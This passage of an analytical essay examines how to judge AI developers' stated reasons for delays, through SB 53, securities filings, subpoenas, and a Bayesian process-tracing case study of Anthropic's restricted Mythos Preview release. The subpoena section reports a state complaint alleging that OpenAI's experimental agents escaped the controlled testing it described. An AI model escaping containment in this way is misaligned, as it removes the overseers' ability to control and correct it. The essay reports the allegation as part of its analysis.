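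In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court has since ruled on the allegation against OpenAI. SB 53 gave OpenAI a reason to defend its interpretation of its framework in public, and its defence was specific enough to check. But the framework's ambiguity would also help OpenAI in court, because a company that misreads an unclear rule can more easily claim good faith. The law therefore also gives developers some reason to write unclear frameworks.

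### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. OpenAI's May framework describes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers in its cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

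A reader can work out the missing tier for hacking, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical and defines Tier 3 in almost the same words as that rating. Because loss of control is not one of the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories, the gap there is more serious. OpenAI did publish a long alignment chapter for Astra, but it didn't say where Astra fell on the company's own scale.

Whether this broke the law depends partly on the wording of SB 53 and of OpenAI's commitments. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", so a lawyer could argue that it never promised a tier for every model.

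OpenAI's two frameworks give some evidence, from a single case, that legal duties lead to vaguer promises. In the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The matching tier in the document written for regulators has no such instruction. But that document also covers more, including loss of control and disasters with more than 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

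### Whom employees can tell

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), the law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include many safety testers but probably not a finance employee who knew the company was short of computing power.

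*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that protected employees can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A false explanation for a delay might qualify as a breach, but an employee who reported a merely incomplete one would be taking a serious risk with their job, particularly since Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that employees who sue under these provisions can win only court orders and legal fees.

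Reporters and outside evaluators are not on the list, so the law offers little to the anonymous sources behind most of what the public knows about rushed testing, or to someone like Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. The law's main effect may be to send evidence to the state, which could publish it years later in a lawsuit.

Employees get stronger protection once their company's shares trade publicly. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a worker fired for reporting suspected fraud on shareholders can win back the job and lost pay. A separate law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reward people whose information leads to large penalties. Neither law is about AI safety, but both could protect an employee who reported that a company had lied to investors about a delay.

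### What companies tell investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration document, even if the mistake was honest. SB 53 is less strict because it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith and doesn't let the public sue.

Securities rules don't require companies to explain every product delay, but companies must disclose known trends and events that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their finances. Their filings may therefore include information that system cards usually lack, such as spending on computing power, dependence on suppliers and the cost of a late product. Anthropic submitted its filing 35 days before announcing its six-week delay, so anything it wrote there about capacity is less likely to have been chosen to fit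 the later explanation. That makes the filing a good place to check whether a shortage of computing power could explain the delay.

In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, found a flaw that had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+, but it told investors in a filing that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue, reasoning that a company can mislead people by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet settled for $350 million, which is 350 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A developer could face the same complaint if it wrote that it "may" have to delay a model when it had already decided to.

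Investors also know that these documents can be vague. In 2020 the SEC told companies to add a short summary if their risk disclosures ran past 15 pages, because the disclosures had become long and generic. A sentence such as "safety concerns could delay our products" is safe for the company, but investors learn almost nothing from it about a particular delay.

The drug companies that described the FDA's refusals in press releases were also subject to securities law, at least if their shares were publicly traded. They still left out most of the agency's reasons, so liability for misleading investors did not stop them from omitting bad news.

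### Subpoenas and sworn testimony

Officials can demand the memos and messages in which a company discussed a release. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on June 12, 2026. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced that Alabama had issued its own subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in in August. But the public usually sees the documents only if someone files them in court.

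California served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued 47 days later. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it was testing its experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. If the state proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards.

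The complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws far older than SB 53, so the state did not need a special AI law to challenge a developer's safety claims. Florida had already sued OpenAI on June 1 under its deceptive practices law.

In that suit, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". Officials can read what a company said publicly, but they have to prove what happened inside the company.

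Sworn testimony is stronger evidence, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side can question them. Mira Murati testified that Altman had misled her about a safety review. She was describing a conversation she took part in, so her testimony is better evidence than an anonymous source's second-hand report. She could still misremember the conversation or hold a grudge, and her testimony doesn't show why OpenAI released GPT-4o when it did.

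Tech Justice Law quotes Murati accusing Altman of "creating chaos" to support a claim about a user's mental health, but the remark is about Altman's management in general. It would help to see the transcript of her testimony, the date of the conversation and any message that records it.

### More honest or just more careful?

Liability helps readers only if it discourages false explanations more than true ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a law a company would attribute a delay to biological risk 80% of the time when that was the real reason, and 60% of the time when the real reason was a shortage of computing power. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so a reader who thought the two reasons equally likely would be 57% confident that biological risk was the real one after reading the company's explanation.

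If a law cut the honest explanations to 70 and the false ones to 20, the ratio would rise to 3.5, and the reader's confidence would rise from 50% to 78%. But lawyers might tell both kinds of company to avoid the subject. If that left 25 honest explanations and 20 false ones, the ratio would be 1.25, slightly lower than with no law, and the reader would rarely get an explanation.

No published study appears to have measured which of these has happened since SB 53 took effect. Developers have not become obviously timid in their cards, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published long ones with embarrassing findings in 2026. But both companies had published embarrassing findings before 2026 too, so the law may have made no difference. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the EU's rules for these models began in August 2025 and the models changed a great deal.

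Better evidence that legal risk affects what companies write down internally comes from Google, one of the main AI developers. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained employees to be careful about what they put in writing, and for years it let many of their chat messages be deleted automatically after a day. If an AI developer handled records of its release decisions the same way, a subpoena might turn up little beyond what the company had already published.

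## Weighing rival explanations: Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders rarely see what a developer wrote about a release before announcing it, but Anthropic left a draft of its Claude Mythos Preview announcement publicly accessible. In the draft, Anthropic said it was going slowly because the model was dangerously good at hacking and expensive to run. Twelve days later, when Anthropic explained in the system card why it had limited the April 2026 release to selected partners, it mentioned only the danger.

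Some critics suspected that cost mattered more than safety, the reason Anthropic gave. They suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to all its customers and used safety as a respectable excuse. The evidence for both explanations comes from a leak, a system card, a competitor, the government and Anthropic's later behaviour, and no single source settles the matter.

### From the leak to the general release

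*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that the draft was one of close to 3,000 unpublished files in an open data store. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that the model was far ahead of any other at hacking, and that organisations would get early access so they could strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

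The Decoder quotes more of the passage on cost, which describes the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and Anthropic as working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Fortune did not publish the whole draft, and the newsletter Understanding AI could not confirm that the copy in circulation was the leaked one, though it matched Fortune's description. Anthropic acknowledged the leak and called the files early drafts of content it had considered publishing. The draft is therefore publicity, not an internal memo debating the decision, but Anthropic wrote it before anyone had challenged that decision.

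Anthropic was short of computing power that spring. The Information reported that its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months, and that Claude had become less reliable because servers could not keep up with demand. By early April annualised sales were $30 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, and Anthropic had cut customers' usage limits during popular coding hours.

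In the card of April 7, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release "largely due to" the model's hacking skills. "Largely" leaves room for another reason, but Anthropic gives none in the section on the release decision. (Drug companies' press releases about FDA refusals had similar gaps.) Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. About 50 organisations got access, for cybersecurity work only. They paid $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

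That same week, OpenAI offered investors a different explanation, that a shortage of computing power "may have impacted" the decision about Mythos. The quoted wording comes from a copy in The Edge Singapore of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), which describes OpenAI's note to investors. OpenAI's source for the claim was the analyst Ben Thompson. In the same note, OpenAI boasted of adding capacity faster than Anthropic. It put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, according to Quartz (2026), which points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

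When Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access, the White House objected, partly because officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "Compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported on May 1. This doesn't address the original suspicion, because a company might have enough capacity for 70 more customers but far too little for millions. Anthropic did address it elsewhere. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, writes that the company had described its motive as purely safety, which is a stronger claim than the card's "largely".

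On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its new filters and gave the less filtered Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Penn gave no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

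In October, Dario Amodei listed the episode among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he wrote that Anthropic had had such models since February, had waited until June for stronger safeguards, and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Counted from February, the wait was about three and a half months. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because a developer has to test any model between first internal use and launch. The June release came nine weeks after the April announcement.

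### Four tests from process tracing

Process tracing is the study of causes within a single case. Historians and political scientists use it when they can't run an experiment or compare hundreds of similar events, for example to find out why a particular war began. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named its four standard tests in a 1997 guide for students. The tests sort evidence by whether we would expect to find it if the explanation were true, and whether we would still expect to find it if the explanation were false.

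Van Evera called merely suggestive evidence a "straw in the wind". If a company blames a delay on a failed safety test, its reputation for caution makes the explanation a little more believable, but cautious companies also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons.

Other evidence is necessary for an explanation to hold. If the test led to the delay, the company must have run it before deciding to delay, so evidence that it ran the test afterwards would rule the explanation out. Van Evera called this a "hoop" test, because an explanation has to pass through the hoop to stay in contention. Showing that the company ran the test first would prove little, since companies run tests before most launches.

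A "smoking gun" is evidence that is sufficient but not necessary to confirm an explanation. If an email from the day of the decision showed the chief executive calling off the launch because of the test result, it would nearly prove the explanation. Not finding such an email would weaken the explanation only slightly, because the chief executive may have given the order by phone.

Evidence that is both necessary and sufficient is "doubly decisive", meaning it confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Such evidence is rare, but a complete recording of the meeting where the company made the decision might qualify.

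The tests correspond to different likelihood ratios. In the table below the figures are invented, and the reader always starts at 50%.

| Kind of evidence | Chance of finding it if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if sought and not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Necessary | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Sufficient | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
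| Both | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Finding necessary evidence for an explanation raises confidence in it hardly more than finding suggestive evidence does, but if necessary evidence is missing, the explanation can be ruled out. Readers of system cards often overlook this. A reader who finds the expected safety reason in a card may feel that the company has confirmed it, when the explanation has only not been ruled out.

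### Sorting the Mythos evidence

| Evidence | Explanation it supports | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: costly, needs efficiency gains | Capacity | Suggestive | A dangerous model can also be expensive |
| Draft: warning about hacking | Safety | Necessary | A worry that first appeared in April would look invented |
| Card: stated reason | Safety | Necessary | A company acting for safety would almost always say so |
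| OpenAI's note to investors | Capacity | Suggestive | A competitor was repeating an analyst |
| White House doubts about capacity | Capacity | Suggestive | Officials believed it, but their evidence is not public |
| Anthropic's denials and Amodei's October post | Safety | Suggestive | Anthropic would probably have said this anyway |
| Fable 5 launched with new filters | Safety | Necessary | A launch without them would have contradicted the stated reason |
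| Mythos 5 still restricted | Safety | Nearly sufficient, but only for June | Same underlying model and price as Fable 5 |

The draft's remark about efficiency is the hardest evidence to interpret. It nearly proves that cost was an obstacle to general release, because a company has little reason to invent one in its own announcement. It is much weaker evidence that cost was the obstacle instead of safety, as critics suspected, because in the same draft Anthropic also warned about hacking and planned to start with defenders.

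The safety explanation also requires that Anthropic believed the model was dangerous, and there is good evidence that it was. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its long simulated attacks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who relays the result in *Claude Mythos #3*, adds that the model got stuck on another simulation and that AISI expected it to struggle against strong defences.

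The published evidence was still thin for so important a decision. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, calls the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness" but compares Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic reported that the model had produced 181 working attacks on Firefox, against 2 from its predecessor. It also reported that human contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but it did not say how often the model raised false alarms. The security company Aisle later reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models. These weaknesses cast more doubt on Anthropic's judgment than on its sincerity, since a company can sincerely overestimate its own model.

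The restriction on Mythos 5 is the most useful evidence for the safety explanation. In June, Anthropic had enough capacity to offer Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model at the same price, but without Fable 5's filters. The missing filters can explain why Mythos 5 wasn't on general sale, while a shortage of computing power can't easily do so. However, Anthropic gave up far fewer sales with this restriction than with its April decision, because it could still sell Fable 5 to nearly all of its customers. In April it had no model of this class to sell them.

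None of this evidence both confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Minutes from the meeting where Anthropic chose a limited release would come closest to doing so, especially if someone there had asked whether the servers could handle a full launch.

### Putting numbers on it

The figures in this calculation are also illustrative. They are guesses that show how the pieces combine, and another reader could defend different ones.

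This estimate starts at even odds between safety and capacity. If safety was the reason, Anthropic would almost certainly have said so in the card, with a probability of perhaps 0.95. A company short of capacity would often have cited safety too. But Anthropic's claim was unusually risky to fake, because partners such as Google and Microsoft would soon find out whether the model could really hack, so 0.70 is a reasonable guess. Dividing 0.95 by 0.70 gives odds of 1.36 to 1 in favor of safety.

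The draft's passage on cost, by contrast, favors the capacity explanation. If safety was the reason, the chance that Anthropic would still have tied general release to better efficiency might be 0.30, since the largest models are often expensive. If capacity was the reason, the chance might be only 0.60, because companies don't always admit such problems in an announcement. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for safety over capacity.

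The evidence from later conduct is that the company launched a filtered model in June while keeping the less filtered one restricted. The safety explanation makes this conduct likely, so its probability under that explanation is set at 0.70. A company that had been waiting for capacity might have done the same out of ordinary prudence, but it could also have released the model with few new safeguards once it had the servers, so the probability under the capacity explanation is set at 0.35. This evidence therefore favors the safety explanation by a ratio of 2 to 1.

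Multiplying these together gives the final odds:

1 × 1.36 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.36

Odds of 1.36 to 1 in favor of the safety explanation correspond to a probability of about 58%. Without the card, the draft and the later conduct would cancel out, and the probability would return to 50%. On these figures, the card's stated reason raises the probability by about 8 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

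| Change to the inputs | Confidence in safety |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The reader starts at 30% | 37% |
| The reader starts at 70% | 76% |
| A company short of capacity would cite safety 90% of the time | 51% |
| The draft is twice as strong for capacity (0.15 against 0.60) | 40% |
| June tells us nothing (0.50 against 0.50) | 40% |
| June is twice as strong for safety (0.80 against 0.20) | 73% |

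A range of 37% to 76% is too wide to conclude whether Anthropic was telling the truth. The reader's starting point matters as much as any single piece of evidence, so people who already trusted Anthropic and people who didn't could both feel confirmed by the same record. Someone starting at even odds would need one more piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 6.6, to be 90% confident in the safety explanation. A memo might be strong enough, but another interview with an Anthropic executive wouldn't be.

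The June figure is the most open to argument. Anthropic had written in the draft that it needed to make the model more efficient before general release, and by then the price had fallen by 60%, as the capacity explanation predicts. But a lower price doesn't prove that the model cost less to run, because Anthropic might have accepted a lower margin to win customers. It had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release, which gave it another reason to want a popular new product. A reader who gives the lower price much weight should lower the June ratio towards 1.

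### Counting one report several times

Multiplying the odds again is valid only if the new item of evidence adds information. Fortune, The Decoder, The Information and Understanding AI all wrote about the draft's passage on cost, but there was only one leak. A reader who treated the first three articles as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 0.5 three times rather than once, and put the safety explanation at 25% instead of 58%.

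The OpenAI note makes it easier to count the same evidence more than once, because the sources repeating it are of different kinds. Thompson is an analyst, OpenAI is a competitor with its own knowledge of the market, and Bloomberg and Quartz are news organisations. But on Mythos, OpenAI cited Thompson, and the press reported what OpenAI had written. If Thompson's analysis deserves a likelihood ratio of 0.8, counting it once lowers the 58% to 52%, while counting it four times lowers it to 36%. OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity may be separate information, but it comes from a competitor, and a total for 2025 doesn't show how much capacity Anthropic could spare for Mythos the following April.

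Anthropic's supporters can make the same mistake if they treat the card, the company's denials, Penn's interview and Amodei's post as independent evidence. All four come from one company with one public position. Multiplying the odds by 1.36 for each would raise confidence in the safety explanation to 77%.

Items that look unrelated, like the draft and the card, can also be dependent. The draft's warning about hacking is some evidence because it is an early record. Suppose it was 1.8 times more likely to appear if safety was the reason than if it wasn't. Once that warning had leaked, though, Anthropic was almost bound to repeat it in April whatever its real reason, so the card's stated reason adds almost nothing. The odds are then 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 = 1.8, or a probability of 64%. Using the full 1.36 for the card as well would count the same statement twice and raise the probability to 71%.

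### When both reasons are real

So far the calculation has treated safety and capacity as rival explanations whose probabilities add up to 100%. That convenient assumption is probably wrong for this decision. A model can be both too dangerous to sell to everyone and too expensive to serve to everyone, and Anthropic described Mythos as both in its own draft.

In April, Mowshowitz thought that a wider release would have been unsafe and that demand would have overwhelmed Anthropic's servers even at $25 and $125 per million tokens. He saw a decent chance that access would stay limited after the direct threat from hacking had passed. Thompson, whom OpenAI had cited for the capacity explanation, reached a similar view in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written in June. He could accept that the cautious launch was justified, and he argued that Anthropic's people sincerely believe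 their safety arguments, which also happen to be good for business. If he is right, even the people who made the decision may be unable to tell which motive came first.

A more useful question is whether Anthropic would have restricted Mythos Preview if it had had plenty of computing power. This question has an answer even when there are two causes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that only safety was enough to cause the restriction, a 20% chance that only capacity was, a 40% chance that either would have been enough alone, and a 10% chance that it took both together. There is then a 70% chance (30 + 40) that Anthropic would have restricted the model even with ample capacity, and a 60% chance (20 + 40) that it would have restricted a harmless but equally expensive model. These add up to more than 100% because the 40% chance that either cause was enough alone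 counts towards both.

Framed this way, the leaked passage on cost weakens Anthropic's account much less. It shows that capacity was a real problem, but Anthropic might have restricted the model even without that problem. The critics would need evidence that Anthropic was ready to sell the model widely if it had enough servers, and nobody has published any.

The form of the restriction suggests that limited capacity was not the only reason for it. A company with too few servers can raise its prices, as Thompson recommended, or ration usage, as Anthropic was already doing with its other models, without restricting what customers use the model for. Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work and promised $100 million in credits so that organisations could check their software. Giving away scarce computing power makes sense for a company that wants to fix security flaws before attackers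 find them. It might also make sense as publicity, though it would be expensive.

Schneier and Lie mention that OpenAI kept GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public because of the danger, in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. By its own account, OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic, so a company can restrict a model that is good at hacking even when it has more computing power than its rival. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had its own reasons to match Anthropic's announcement, and GPT-5.4-Cyber was a specialised version of a model it already sold.

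Together with the continued restriction on Mythos 5, this makes it more likely than not that Anthropic would have limited Mythos Preview even with ample capacity. How long it would have done so is much less certain. By June the filters were ready and the price was down, but outsiders can't tell which had been holding up the launch. Anthropic might have had safe filters in May and waited for servers, or the reverse. Amodei's claim that the company lost much of its lead because of safety depends on the filters having caused the delay. From late April the White House was also resisting wider access, so part of the continued restriction was not Anthropic's choice.

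Understanding AI suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its lead by keeping its best model from competitors who might learn from it. Google and Microsoft did have access as partners, but Anthropic's terms limited what they could do with the model. This motive could have operated alongside the other two. It seems to conflict with Amodei's complaint about a sacrificed lead, but both could be true, since Anthropic's own staff were using the model while customers waited.

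### Did the safety framework require it?

The card's footnote barely helps to choose between the safety and capacity explanations, because Anthropic could have made a voluntary decision for either reason. It is much stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether the Responsible Scaling Policy forced Anthropic to restrict the model.

Anthropic had good reason to claim that its policy compelled the decision, since the policy's critics doubt that such frameworks ever stop a profitable launch. If the policy had compelled it, the chance that Anthropic would deny this in writing might be 2%. If it hadn't, the chance that Anthropic would mention the fact might be 40%. The ratio is 20, which takes a reader from even odds to about 95% confidence that the policy didn't compel the decision. In process-tracing terms, the footnote with the denial is a smoking gun, because it is nearly sufficient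 to establish that conclusion, but its absence would have been little evidence against it.

Anthropic wrote both the footnote and the stated reason in the same document, but the footnote is much stronger evidence because Anthropic would have been unlikely to write it if it were false. Some doubt remains because the denial has one advantage for Anthropic. A company can reverse a voluntary decision without showing that it has met the policy's conditions, as it would have to for a compulsory one.

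The rest of the card supports the footnote. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It wrote that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic gave hacking as its reason for holding the model back, but hacking was not a major category in the policy. In *Claude Mythos*, his review of the card, Mowshowitz found this alarming because Anthropic already had the model when it issued that version of the policy. He took some comfort that Anthropic had held the model back without being told to. The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the model's risks, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that it did so late, but this requirement did not restrict access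 to the model.

Anthropic states in the footnote that no requirement of its policy was behind the April decision, so Mythos Preview should not be counted among the releases that safety frameworks have stopped. Without the footnote, an outsider might easily have concluded otherwise, because the decision looks like an application of one of the policy's rules. According to Understanding AI, an appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to delay a model with "significant capabilities" if no competitor has released one, until it has a strong argument for going ahead or has lost its lead.
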